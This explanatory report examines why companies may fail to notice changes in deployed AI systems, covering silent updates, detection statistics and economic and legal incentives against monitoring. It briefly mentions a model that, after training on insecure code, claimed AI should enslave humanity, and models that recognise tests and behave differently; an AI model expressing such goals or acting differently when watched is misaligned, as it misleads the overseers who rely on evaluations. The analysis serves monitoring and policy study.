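# Incentives that keep organisations from noticing their deployed AI has changed

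## In what ways can an AI system change after release, and what does it take to notice?

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring its behaviour or effects after people have begun to use it. Companies commonly test systems before release, but the results apply only to the system as it was when tested. Months later, the same product may answer differently because its maker updated it, someone altered its settings, or the circumstances it deals with have changed. Detecting these changes can be expensive. A company that learns its product has got worse may have to repair it, tell customers or regulators, pay compensation or stop selling it. Some of these consequences follow only once the company knows, so it may benefit from monitoring less. Economists, accountants and organisational researchers have studied this incentive in other industries, and their work is relevant to why AI companies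 and their customers may notice changes late.

In this report, the developer is the organisation that builds the AI model and usually controls its updates. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model in its own work or product, such as a bank with a chatbot on its website. A behaviour change is any difference between what a system does now and what it did when someone approved it, whatever the cause. Even when a change is an improvement, the old test results no longer describe the system.

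### Where changes come from

Most of the examples below involve large language models, programs that generate text in response to a request. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Further training changes these weights, and can change the model's behaviour on tasks very different from the one that prompted the update. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code. Afterwards, the model's answers to unrelated questions included the claim that AI should enslave humanity.

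An operator can also change a chatbot without changing its weights, by editing the system prompt, a block of standing instructions placed before every conversation. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, encountered a modified system prompt in three separate incidents in 2025. Grok's maker, xAI, and its staff blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

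Settings and surrounding software can matter just as much. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on a set of puzzle games with the benchmark's official software. The same model scored 38.3% after OpenAI switched on two settings. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available from move to move, and the other summarised long histories instead of cutting them off. Operators can just as easily lower a system's performance, for instance by shortening its reasoning to save money.

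A deployer usually reaches a model over the internet and asks for it by name, and the supplier can replace the model while keeping the name. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, trace one such name, deepseek-chat, through ten releases in nineteen months, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek listed in public notes. They call a change a "silent update" only if it materially affects what users experience and the supplier does not disclose it. The effects can be large. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how OpenAI's models respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and found a complete reversal in behaviour when they queried the same model name two months apart. Suppliers often make such changes for ordinary reasons, like cutting computing costs or blocking a newly discovered way round the safety rules.

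Systems can also change through use. Many chatbots store notes about a user and insert them into later conversations, so two people asking the same question can get different answers. The weights stay fixed, and deleting the note undoes the effect. In continual learning, the weights themselves update as people use the system. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from users' reactions. Users who push back against a refusal usually have a legitimate purpose, so over thousands of conversations the assistant refuses less and less, even though nobody attacked it or planned the change. As of January 2026, according to the essay, continual learning had not yet reached the leading models on any scale.

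Drift, in the strict sense, needs no change to the system at all. It is a loss of fit between an unchanged model and the data or setting in which it works. A coding assistant trained in January knows nothing of software libraries released in March. A customer-service system that did well with one country's customers may do badly when the company expands into another. (Kaplan and many others use "drift" for any change in a model's behaviour, which blurs the question of who caused it.)

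Developers and deployers have different evidence of change. The developer knows when it has retrained a model, replaced one behind a fixed name or altered the software on its own servers. A deployer that receives no announcement can see at most that the answers have changed, and it has little means of checking further. Abraham and Bucknall looked at nine developers and found that none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model on offer is the one in the safety documents. Prompts, settings and stored notes are visible to whichever organisation controls them. The deployer has most of the evidence about consequences, such as whether a loan application contained errors or a customer gave up and telephoned instead. It may also be the only one to know that its customers or documents have changed. The developer can miss this kind of drift because its own tests still return the same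 scores.

### The steps of noticing

*AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant that has listed non-stop flights first for months, as its operator instructed. After an unannounced model update, it sometimes ignores the instruction. The software raises no error, and response times look normal. Customer satisfaction starts to dip, but nobody identifies the pattern until it has gone on for weeks.

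To catch this sooner, the operator first needs a baseline record of how the assistant performed at approval, on a known set of requests and under known settings. The record should include the settings because they can hide a change. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. An operator who approved the model in one mode and later switched to the other to save money would have no valid baseline.

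The operator then has to measure again. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language models safely, recommends testing every update on a fixed set of requests plus a fresh set, since the fixed set alone will miss new kinds of request. It also defines a simple measure of change between one version of a system and the next:

$$D = \Pr[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ produces for request $x$, such as answering, declining or handing over to a person, and $D$ is the share of requests for which the type differs between versions. When $D$ is above zero, the operator should inspect the requests whose type changed, but the change may be harmless. A fault can also leave $D$ at zero. The travel assistant, for example, answers the customer both before and after the update, so $D$ stays at zero while the flights appear in the wrong order. The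 operator needs a second test that scores the content of the answers.

The next step is to set a threshold for how large a difference counts as a change. This should be done before testing, because someone who has already seen a disappointing result can find a reason to call it tolerable. Kaplan recommends sampling the same unchanged model twice to learn how much results differ by chance and, when a test finds no change, reporting how large a change it could have missed. Scoring traits separately also helps, since in Kaplan's experiments a single overall score would have hidden changes concentrated in a few traits.

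A test result above the threshold changes nothing until someone with the authority to respond sees it and acts, whether by restoring an earlier version, rewriting the prompt, warning customers, changing supplier or withdrawing the product. The analyst who runs the tests can rarely do any of this alone.

### How a real fall hides in normal variation

Suppose an assistant handled 90% of requests correctly at approval and now handles 87%. At a million requests a month, that means 30,000 more failures. The company reruns 200 test cases to check whether performance has changed.

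An assistant whose true accuracy is still 90% will get 174 or fewer of 200 cases right (87% or less) about one time in ten, so a score of 87% is weak evidence of a decline. If the company tested 200 cases at approval, tests another 200 now, and accepts a difference as real only if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, it will detect a real fall from 90% to 87% in only about 15% of attempts. To detect it in 80% of attempts, the company needs roughly 1,770 cases in each round.

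Good records reduce the burden. If long experience has fixed the 90% figure precisely, only the new round adds uncertainty, and a standard formula, which *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) applies to a similar problem, gives the number of cases:

$$n \geq \frac{(1.96\sqrt{0.90 \times 0.10} + 0.84\sqrt{0.87 \times 0.13})^2}{0.03^2} \approx 840$$

The square roots measure how much individual results vary at each success rate, 1.96 and 0.84 reflect how many false alarms and misses the company will tolerate, and 0.03 is the fall in success rate it wants to detect. Because 0.03 is squared, detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many cases.

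The same arithmetic, worked backwards, gives the minimum detectable effect, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains as the smallest difference a test can reliably separate from noise. With 200 cases in each round, this is about ten percentage points, so the company could count on noticing a fall from 90% to 80%, but not a much smaller one.

Changes in the rate of rare harms are even harder to detect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a tester needs about 4,670 prompts for each version to tell a 1% rate of unsafe answers from a 0.5% rate. HarmBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests, has 400 in the version analysed there, which gives about a 19% chance of detecting the difference. AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, also vary from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus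 (2026) ran each agent ten times, unchanged, on the same 500 programming tasks. The gap between an agent's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

### Not looking, not concluding, not telling

Suppose three travel companies each sell the faulty assistant for three months without telling customers. They look identical from outside, but the first ran no tests after launch. The second tested weekly and saw scores fall below the threshold in the second week, but its staff attributed each bad result to noise. At the third, an engineer established in the second week that the update had broken the assistant and told no one.

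Failures to look, to conclude and to tell each require different evidence. To show that a company did not look, an investigator needs its test schedules, budgets and logs, and above all a comparison with what it did measure. A company that tracks sales every minute but never tracks answer quality has made a choice, though perhaps not a guilty one. To show that a company failed to conclude, the investigator can re-analyse the scores and complaints it held at each date, judge when a competent reader would have recognised the problem, and check whether anyone changed the threshold in the meantime. Accounting researchers use this method to study delayed recognition, the recording of a loss later than the available evidence warranted. Only a dated message, a memo or a witness can reveal a failure to tell, by proving that somebody had already reached the conclusion.

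Whether a company knew that its AI had changed depends on whose knowledge counts. If an engineer knew and the directors did not, the engineer failed to tell them, and the directors may have failed to check. A finding that the company did or did not know obscures the difference between these failures.

### The rival explanation

Organisations may fail to monitor their AI simply because monitoring is hard, even if nobody wants to avoid the results. A hospital that uses AI to summarise consultations can judge the summaries only by having clinicians compare them with what patients and doctors said. One round of checking 1,770 summaries, at five minutes each, takes nearly 150 hours and requires reading private conversations. Many tasks have no agreed right answer, and some models can recognise a test and may behave differently in it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao,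 Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists missing standards, cost, scarce staff and privacy among the barriers that practitioners report, alongside competitive pressure. A small deployer facing these barriers may do no monitoring only because it lacks the money.

However, the difficulty of detecting changes only partly excuses organisations that miss them. Kaplan's method detected shifts of a few percentage points by comparing results on the same modest set of questions before and after. For some models, Chauvin and colleagues estimate that an hourly check for any change by the supplier would cost about 14 US cents a year, although such a check cannot show whether the answers have become worse.

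The two explanations predict different patterns. If difficulty is the main obstacle, monitoring should spread as it gets cheaper, and companies should know as little about improvements in their products as about declines. If companies are avoiding the answer, the gaps should be concentrated where a bad result would trigger a duty or a payment, even where measurement is cheap. The two can be hard to distinguish in a single case, because a company can use noise as an excuse not to investigate. A company that sees 87% on 200 cases can honestly call the result inconclusive and still choose not to run the roughly 1,500 more cases that would settle the matter.

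## When does a company gain by not finding out?

A company that decides against running 1,500 more test cases saves whatever the cases would have cost. If they would have cost almost nothing, the decision is harder to explain. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information cannot, on average, leave a lone decision-maker worse off, because anyone who dislikes the answer can ignore it and act as before. If $u(a,\theta)$ is the payoff from action $a$ when the true state of the world is $\theta$, then

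$$E[\max_a u(a,\theta)] \geq \max_a E[u(a,\theta)]$$

The left side is the average payoff of someone who learns the state and then picks the best action. The right side is the best average payoff open to someone who must pick without knowing. (Some philosophers dispute even this: Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that looking first is rational only when it makes the action depend on the answer.)

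Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI product has changed harmfully. Repairing it would cost the company $2 million, and leaving a harmful change unrepaired would cost $6 million on average. If the company cannot check, its cheapest option is to do nothing, which costs $0.6 million on average, compared with $2 million for repairing regardless. If it can check for free, it repairs only when necessary, which costs $0.2 million on average, so the check is worth $0.4 million.

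Suppose the company also faces a cost of knowing of 5 million, which it pays only if it finds the change. Finding and repairing a change then costs 7 million, or 0.7 million on average. That is more than the 0.6 million the company expects to lose by staying ignorant, so it does better to refuse even a free check. Good's argument fails here because the company cannot ignore what it learns. Regulators, courts and customers treat it differently once it knows, whatever it does next.

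### A simple model of the choice

This model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A harmful change occurs with probability $q$. Monitoring costs $c$ and always finds the change, repair costs $F$ and prevents all the harm, and the cost of knowing is $K$. If the company does not monitor, someone traces the harm back to it with probability $s$. The company then pays $L$, plus a penalty $N$ for not having looked.

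Monitoring therefore costs the company $c + q(F + K)$ on average, and not monitoring costs it $qs(L + N)$. Dividing both by $q$, the company monitors only if

$$\frac{c}{q} + F + K < s(L + N)$$

The term $c/q$ is what the company spends on monitoring for each harmful change it finds. If a harmful change occurs in one period in ten, the company pays for ten rounds of checks to find one.

Take $q = 0.1$ and $s = 0.3$, and in millions, $c = 0.2$, $F = 2$, $K = 5$, $L = 20$ and $N = 0$. The left side is 9 and the right side is 6, so the company does not look. Suppose the change would do 40 million of harm, much of it to people who are never compensated. For society, finding and repairing it costs 4 million, or 9 million if all of $K$ is a real cost rather than a transfer from the company to others. Both figures are far below 40 million, so looking is worthwhile for society.

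| Case | Cost of looking, $c/q + F + K$ | Cost of not looking, $s(L + N)$ | Does the company look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 9 | 6 | No |
| Penalty for not having looked, $N = 15$ | 9 | 10.5 | Yes |
| Lower cost of knowing, $K = 1$ | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| Harm easier to trace, $s = 0.5$ | 9 | 10 | Yes |
| Harm hard to trace, $s = 0.1$ | 9 | 2 | No |
| Harm hard to trace, and $N = 15$ | 9 | 3.5 | No |

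Only costs that depend on the company's knowledge belong in $K$. If a court would order the same compensation whether or not the company knew, that compensation belongs in $L$. A duty to report is a better candidate for $K$. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), which studies companies' annual reports, suggests that being specific about AI risks may expose a company to liability or put off investors. In the 1990s, the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen raised a similar worry about corporate criminal liability.

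$K$ must also be hard to escape. A company that could find the change, repair it and tell nobody would compare 4 with 6 and so would look for it. Test logs, emails and former employees make such secrecy risky, so a company might prefer that nobody run the test.

The last two rows of the table concern changes that users cannot see or trace. If a shop's chatbot starts quoting the wrong prices, customers complain and attach screenshots. But when a screening tool starts turning down more good job applicants, each applicant sees only a rejection, and nobody outside the company can compare this month's rejections with last month's. The model predicts that companies will monitor changes like the screening tool's least, although outsiders are least able to catch them. A penalty for not monitoring has little effect here, because the company pays it only after someone has traced the harm. At $s = 0.1$,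 the penalty would have to exceed 70 million to change the company's decision.

Harms that users cannot trace are often hard for the company to measure too, so the best test of this prediction is a case like the screening tool, where the company holds all the records and could easily compare them.

### The appeal of a weak test

In practice, monitoring can miss the change. As calculated earlier, a comparison of 200 cases before and after detects a fall from 90% to 87% only about 15% of the time. At that detection rate, and with no penalty for ignorance, $c/q$ becomes $0.2/(0.1 \times 0.15)$, or about 13.3 million per change found, so the company would not look even if $K$ were zero.

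A weak test becomes more attractive once there is a penalty for not having looked. Suppose $N = 15$ and any test at all counts as having looked. For each harmful change, not testing costs the company 10.5 million and a perfect test costs 9 million. A test that catches 15% of changes, at the same price, costs

$$2 + 0.15 \times 7 + 0.85 \times 6 = 8.15$$

The company pays 2 million for testing. If the test finds the change, the company pays another 7 million for repair and the cost of knowing. If the test misses it, the company bears its usual expected loss of 6 million but avoids the penalty. The weak test is the cheapest of the three options because finding the change still costs the company more than missing it. With $K = 1$ and no penalty, a perfect test costs 5 million and the weak one 7.55 million, so the company prefers the test that finds the change. In the simple model, either a penalty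 for ignorance or a lower cost of knowing gets the company to test, but only a lower cost of knowing makes it want a good test.

Sellers in other markets can also choose what to measure and what to reveal. *Test Design*, an economic model of these choices, predicts that simple pass/fail certification tests will dominate when sellers make them.

### Ordinary underinvestment

A company can also neglect monitoring for a more familiar reason, which is that other people bear most of the harm. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build their account of AI deployment on this problem. They assume that human time limits checking, and write the cost of verifying a task $i$ as

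$$c_H(i) = w \cdot \frac{t_{fb}(i)}{S_{nm}}$$

where $w$ is the wage of an expert checker, $t_{fb}$ is how long the true outcome takes to show itself, and $S_{nm}$ is the checker's experience. A compiler error shows up in milliseconds, and a bad investment may take years. The company checks only when this cost is below a verification budget $B$, the most it is willing to pay for safety. Where AI is cheap to use and expensive to check, the company deploys it unchecked. It bets that its own loss from a failure will be smaller than the cost of checking, and leaves the remaining risk to everyone else.

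The company in that account would welcome the answer if it were free, but does not want to pay for it. A free answer corresponds to $K = 0$ in the monitoring inequality. With the starting numbers, looking and repairing then costs 4 million per change, and the company looks whenever $s$ is above 0.2. With $K = 5$, it looks only when $s$ is above 0.45. Between those two values, the cost of finding out stops it from looking. Below 0.2, it would not look even if finding out were free, because too little of the harm comes back to it.

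The two problems respond differently to cheaper monitoring. In Catalini and colleagues' model, companies check more when checking gets cheaper or when liability raises $B$. (They warn that companies may use AI to check AI, which is cheap but can miss errors when both systems share the same blind spots.) Cheaper monitoring may change nothing when the obstacle is the cost of knowing. With the starting numbers, even free monitoring leaves 7 on one side and 6 on the other. One way to tell the two problems apart is therefore to offer a company the result for free. A company that was only saving money should accept, while one avoiding the answer should decline, perhaps by refusing outside researchers access or asking them not to send their findings.

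### Why silence need not reveal bad news

So far $K$ has been a fixed sum, but part of it comes from customers, who buy less when they learn that a product is worse. A company might hope to avoid this loss by keeping quiet. Economists once had a strong reason to think this would fail, an argument known as unravelling, which *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) describes. The company with the best product announces its quality to stand apart from the rest. Customers then lower their estimate of the companies that stay silent, so the second-best company gains by speaking, then the third, and so on. In the end only the company with the worst product stays silent, and customers can infer from its silence that its product is the worst.

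The argument depends on several assumptions, including that every seller knows the quality of its own product. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, drop that assumption. In their model, a company must pay to find out how much harm its product does, and the cost varies by company. Customers know the general spread of risks but cannot see whether a given company has investigated, so if it discloses nothing, they cannot tell whether it found bad news or never looked.

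A small example makes the steps easier to follow. Each product does harm $h$ of either 0 or 0.4 to whoever buys it, with equal odds. The product's value to customers, before subtracting the harm, is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and it costs nothing to make. At price $p$, the share of people who buy is $1 - p - h$. The company earns most by charging $(1 - h)/2$, which gives a profit of

$$\pi(h) = \frac{(1-h)^2}{4}$$

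That is 0.25 for a harmless product, 0.09 for a harmful one, and 0.16 when customers expect the average harm of 0.2.

Suppose disclosure is voluntary and half the companies can test their product for 0.015, while for the other half a test costs 0.10. Of every 100 companies, the 50 with cheap tests use them. About 25 learn that their product is harmless and announce it. The other 25 learn that it is harmful and say nothing, as do the 50 that never tested. In general, customers' estimate of harm from a silent company, $\bar{h}$, must satisfy

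$$\bar{h} = r\,E[h] + (1-r)\,E[h \mid h \geq \bar{h}]$$

where $r$ is the share of silent companies that are truly ignorant. Here $r$ is two-thirds and $\bar{h}$ is about 0.27. A company that knows its product does harm of 0.4 therefore passes for one that does 0.27, and earns 0.134 instead of 0.09. It hides among companies that have nothing to tell, an idea that Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, traces through a line of models going back to 1985.

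This hurts the ignorant companies, since their true average harm is only 0.2. They would like to prove that they have not looked, but Polinsky and Shavell assume they cannot, because a private auditor has no reliable way to establish what a company does not know. The state has better tools, such as subpoenas and testimony under oath.

### What a duty to disclose does to testing

Now suppose the law requires companies to publish whatever they find. Customers conclude that a silent company has not tested and expect harm of 0.2, so the company earns 0.16. A company that tests earns 0.25 or 0.09, an average of 0.17, so the information is worth 0.01 to it.

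Under voluntary disclosure, good news raises the company's profit to 0.25, and after bad news it keeps quiet and earns what it would have earned without testing. The information is worth half the gain from good news:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\pi(0) - \pi(\bar{h})\right] \geq \frac{1}{2}(0.25 - 0.16) = 0.045$$

With the 100 companies above it is about 0.058. The difference arises because voluntary disclosure encourages testing in two ways: it spares a company the effect of bad news, and it makes customers suspect any company that is silent. A duty to disclose removes both incentives to test. In the example, the companies whose tests cost 0.015 all stop testing, and nobody learns anything. Dranove and Jin give the case of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish all the findings.

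Still, 0.01 is more than zero, so a company that could test for 0.005 would do so and publish the result. A duty to disclose makes companies test less, but they would still test if it cost them nothing. Polinsky and Shavell prove that this holds generally in their model, with an argument much like Good's. Once the company learns $h$, it can adjust its price just enough to keep sales where they were, and on average it earns the same as before. If a different price would earn more, the company gains from knowing $h$. The earlier model gave a harsher result, a 5-million cost of knowing, because good news brought no matching benefit.

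Which rule is better for society can depend on how likely products are to be dangerous. Polinsky and Shavell give two examples that differ only in this likelihood. When 20% of products are dangerous, the same companies test under both rules, and mandatory disclosure produces higher welfare (0.79 against 0.70) because customers also learn about bad results. When 75% are dangerous, no company tests under mandatory disclosure. Under voluntary disclosure, half of the companies test, and the few that find their products safe disclose this. More customers then buy those products, and welfare is slightly higher (0.163 against 0.15).

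### Strict liability

Both problems so far arise because customers bear the harm. Strict liability moves it to the company, which must compensate customers for any harm, however careful it was. Customers then have no reason to ask about the risk, and the share who buy is 1 minus the price, whatever $h$ is. The harm becomes a production cost. In the example, the company charges 0.5 for a harmless product and 0.7 for a harmful one, so fewer customers buy the harmful one. The company's profit is again $(1-h)^2/4$. Information is worth 0.01 whether or not the law requires disclosure, because the company gains nothing by hiding it. This is why Polinsky and Shavell find the two disclosure rules equivalent under strict liability.

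Negligence does not have the same effect, because every company in the model takes the care the law requires and is therefore not liable. Customers bear the remaining harm, and the earlier points about disclosure without liability still apply.

Under strict liability, customers do need to know the risk if they can protect themselves, for instance by having a person check an AI system's answers. Their precautions reduce the accidents that the company has to pay for, so Polinsky and Shavell expect companies to volunteer even bad news in this case, provided that careless customers cannot claim compensation.

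The result also assumes that every victim recovers the full loss. If people trace only 30% of the harm, the company still avoids paying for most of it, and customers again have a reason to care about the risk. In the monitoring model, strict liability for the whole 40 million raises the right side from 6 to 12, so the company looks. At $s = 0.2$ the right side is only 8, so the company doesn't look unless the new rule also lowers $K$. The rule may well lower $K$, because the company would now owe compensation that previously depended on what it knew.

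### Is the information useful?

Finding a harmful change is useful to society largely because someone can then repair it. Other information only helps one side of a sale. Schweizer (2013), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information as a Hold-up Problem*, recalls Cicero's merchant, who brings grain to famine-stricken Rhodes and knows that more ships are on the way. Keeping silent gets him a better price but brings no extra grain. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, calls such information mere foreknowledge and distinguishes it from information that can raise the value of what is for sale. He concludes that sellers who may keep silent have too strong an incentive to gather information, because they spend money to learn things that only shift the bargain in their favour. He finds mandatory disclosure by sellers socially desirable.

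That conclusion is more favourable to mandatory disclosure than that of the later paper with Polinsky, and much of the difference seems to come from who gains from the information. In the 1994 model, the seller names a price and the buyer can only accept or refuse, so the seller gains the full value of any useful discovery. In the later model, customers keep part of it. With straight-line demand, as in the example above, information under mandatory disclosure is worth exactly twice as much to society as to the company, 0.02 against 0.01. The company therefore skips a test that costs 0.015, even though the test is worth more than that to society. Schweizer reaches a similar result with a model in which the two sides share bargaining power. Whoever investigates then has to share the gains, and generally investigates too little under mandatory disclosure.

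Both models also assume that the seller initially knows no more about the risk than the buyer. But a developer that has just retrained its model, or has seen complaints rise, knows more than the buyer does. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) examines this situation using the example of a homeowner who suspects that there is underground water beneath the house. A survey would make it possible to repair the foundations, but the owner would have to show it to buyers. Owners with little reason to worry commission surveys to prove that their houses are sound. Owners with the most reason to worry don't, so that buyers will assume their houses are average. The duty to disclose therefore leads to surveys mainly where they are least useful. This suggests that an AI company may thoroughly test a stable product and publish the results, but not test the one its own engineers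 have doubts about.

Bar-Gill and Porat also mention that an owner can treat a whole property for termites without finding out whether it has any. An AI company can similarly restore an earlier version of its model as a routine measure. If that costs 0.5 million instead of 2 million and the other starting numbers stay the same, it is cheaper than doing nothing (0.6 million on average) or looking (0.75 million). The company prevents any further harm but never learns whether the model was causing any, and neither does anyone the model has already harmed.

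### How well the assumptions hold

When disclosure is voluntary, a company gains from testing only if the results are good and customers believe them. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a reputable independent body could vouch for the results. AI developers rarely offer such strong assurance, and none of the nine that Abraham and Bucknall studied let outsiders confirm even which model was on offer. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of how hidden quality affects AI markets, points out that developers can choose which benchmark results to publish. If customers discount all such claims, the value of testing falls towards zero, even for a company with an excellent product.

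A customer can also ask whether the company has investigated and found anything bad. Bar-Gill and Porat observe that if the law requires a truthful answer, asking turns voluntary disclosure into mandatory disclosure. In the example above, this would reduce the value of testing from 0.058 to 0.01. A large deployer that questions its supplier closely may therefore get honest answers from a supplier that has tested less.

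Customers may not draw the right conclusion from a company's silence. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), some participants held private information and decided whether to reveal it to others. They disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many of those who received nothing were not suspicious enough unless they got repeated feedback. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a seller with some customers who do not realise that a problem is possible. The more of these customers there are, the less likely the seller is to disclose.

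Trusting customers weaken a company's incentive to monitor its product after release more than either paper's setting suggests. Suppose customers assume that a product which was harmless at launch still is. In the numerical example, a company that never tests then earns 0.25. If it tests and must publish the results, it earns 0.17 on average, so the information is worth minus 0.08 and the company would refuse it even for free. If it may keep the results private, the information is worth nothing, because good results would only confirm what customers already believe. Polinsky and Shavell's result that companies gather less information, but still gather some, depends on customers already expecting some harm, and many may expect none after an unannounced update.

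Silence about AI risks is also so common that customers have little reason to treat any one company's silence as a warning. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) read public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies and estimate that 62% of the top 1,000 acknowledge no AI risks. They note that a company may manage a risk well without mentioning it, or mention one it does not manage. Disclosure is more common in American filings. *Whose Risks Count?* cites a count in which 72% of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. However, naming AI as a risk in general terms is a low bar, and neither figure concerns changes in a particular product.

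The models treat the company as one person who weighs every cost. But the manager who approved an update may suffer at once if a test shows that it went wrong, and may have changed jobs by the time anyone sues. Such a manager faces more of $K$ than of $L$.

The costs can also fall on two companies. Suppose a developer and a deployer would each pay half of the 20 million if someone traced the harm, and that knowing about the change costs neither of them anything extra. Whichever one monitors and repairs spends 4 million per harmful change but saves itself only 3 million, so neither does it, even though the work would save the two companies 6 million in total.

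## Does the law penalise companies for knowing?

The previous section used an invented figure of 5 million for the cost of knowing. American law can create a real cost in two ways. Some rules make a company liable only if it knew about a problem. Others make it liable whether or not it knew, but its own findings help other people prove the case. A few doctrines do the opposite and penalise companies for staying ignorant.

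### Monitoring as evidence

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) describes how the law can penalise companies for monitoring their employees. Under US law, a company is generally liable for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it tried to stop them. A heavy fine gives the company a reason to monitor its staff, but monitoring deters only some of them. It also makes the authorities more likely to learn about the crimes that still happen, because prosecutors can demand the company's records.

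Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, illustrate this with an example. Without monitoring, five employees break the law, and the authorities detect each wrong with a probability of 1/5. With monitoring, only three break the law, but the probability of detection rises to 1/2. If the fine for each detected wrong is $F$ and monitoring costs $M$, the company expects to pay

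$$5 \times \tfrac{1}{5} \times F = F \quad \text{without monitoring, and} \quad 3 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times F + M = 1.5F + M \quad \text{with it.}$$

Monitoring prevents two wrongs and still leaves the company worse off. A higher fine widens the gap, which is $0.5F + M$. In general, if monitoring changes the number of wrongs from $n_0$ to $n_1$ and the probability of detection from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the company monitors only if

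$$M < (n_0p_0 - n_1p_1)F$$

A fine can induce monitoring only if the bracket is positive, and even then it may have to be far larger than the harm justifies. In a second example, monitoring cuts the number of wrongs from five to two and raises the probability of detection from 1/5 to 1/3. If each wrong does harm $h$, monitoring saves society $3h$. A fine of $3h$ would make a company that monitors pay, on average, for exactly the harm it causes, but monitoring would reduce its expected fines by only $h$. For monitoring to reduce them by the full $3h$, the fine would have to be $9h$. The company would then pay three times the harm it causes, and would spend too much on other precautions and produce too little.

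*Corporate Crime and Deterrence* adds that very harsh penalties can discourage monitoring in another way. If a single conviction would destroy the company, and monitoring can reduce misconduct but not eliminate it, the company has little reason to spend more on monitoring.

This argument needs adjusting for AI because the prospect of monitoring can deter an employee but has no effect on a model that an update has already broken. Monitoring helps instead by letting the company repair the model and stop further harm. Arlen and Kraakman accept that companies have more reason to monitor when detection ends a continuing wrong. But the findings still expose the company to claims for harm already done, so its incentive to monitor depends on how long the fault has lasted.

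Suppose a faulty update has done $1 million of harm a month for $t$ months, and the product will run for another 12. The company pays for the harm that victims can trace to it, which is 20% if it never looks for the fault and 50% if it does, because its findings become evidence. Ignoring the costs of testing and repair, the company pays $0.5t$ million if it looks now and fixes the fault, and $0.2(t + 12)$ million if it never looks. On these invented numbers, looking saves the company money in the first eight months and loses it money after that, so a company that has neglected monitoring for long enough has a reason to continue.

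### Lower penalties for companies that look

Arlen and Kraakman propose two levels of penalty. A company that monitors properly and reports what it finds pays a residual penalty for each wrong, and other companies pay a higher default penalty. The residual penalty is still substantial, because a company that escaped all liability would have too little reason to prevent wrongs in other ways. The residual penalty equals the harm divided by the probability of detection, or $2h$ in the first example. With three wrongs and half of them detected, the company expects to pay $1.5 \times 2h = 3h$, the full harm.

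The default penalty, $F_H$, has to meet two conditions:

$$M + 3h \leq 5 \times \tfrac{1}{5} \times F_H \quad \text{and} \quad 2h \leq g F_H$$

The first makes monitoring cheaper than not monitoring. The second makes reporting a wrong cheaper than hiding it once the company has found it, where $g$ is the chance that the authorities would find out anyway. If $h$ and $M$ are both $1 million and $g$ is 80%, the default penalty must be at least $4 million. If it is $5 million, a company that doesn't monitor expects to pay $5 million, while one that does expects to pay $4 million. A company that finds a wrong pays $2 million if it reports the wrong and expects to pay $4 million if it hides it. A company that monitored properly but missed the wrong still gets the lower penalty.

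A court has to decide what counts as proper monitoring, which is difficult. Arlen and Kraakman expect courts to judge equipment, such as a video camera, more easily than human effort. AI companies' test logs fall between the two. A court could easily confirm that a company had tested its model every week, but would find it harder to judge whether the tests could have detected the fault. As the previous section showed, a company may prefer a weak test if it satisfies the rule.

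US sentencing guidelines have followed a version of this approach since 1991. Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, argues that their discounts are too small to offset the added risk of punishment, especially for large companies whose managers took part in the crime. She cites evidence that crimes at publicly held companies lasted as long after the guidelines as before. That fits her explanation, but it could have other causes. Since 1999, the Justice Department has offered a stronger incentive by encouraging prosecutors not to charge companies that police themselves well.

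### Three standards of liability

Much of the law that applies to AI companies is civil, and different civil claims treat ignorance differently.

| Standard | Is a company liable if it never looked? | What changes if it looked and found the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Yes, if someone traces the harm to it | Its records can make the harm easier to trace |
| Negligence | Yes, if a reasonable company would have looked | It must respond reasonably, and can no longer call the harm unforeseeable |
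| Liability for actual knowledge | Usually not | It may become liable if it carries on as before |

As the previous section explained, a company under strict liability gains nothing by hiding information if every victim recovers the full loss. But many victims recover nothing, so Arlen's argument applies.

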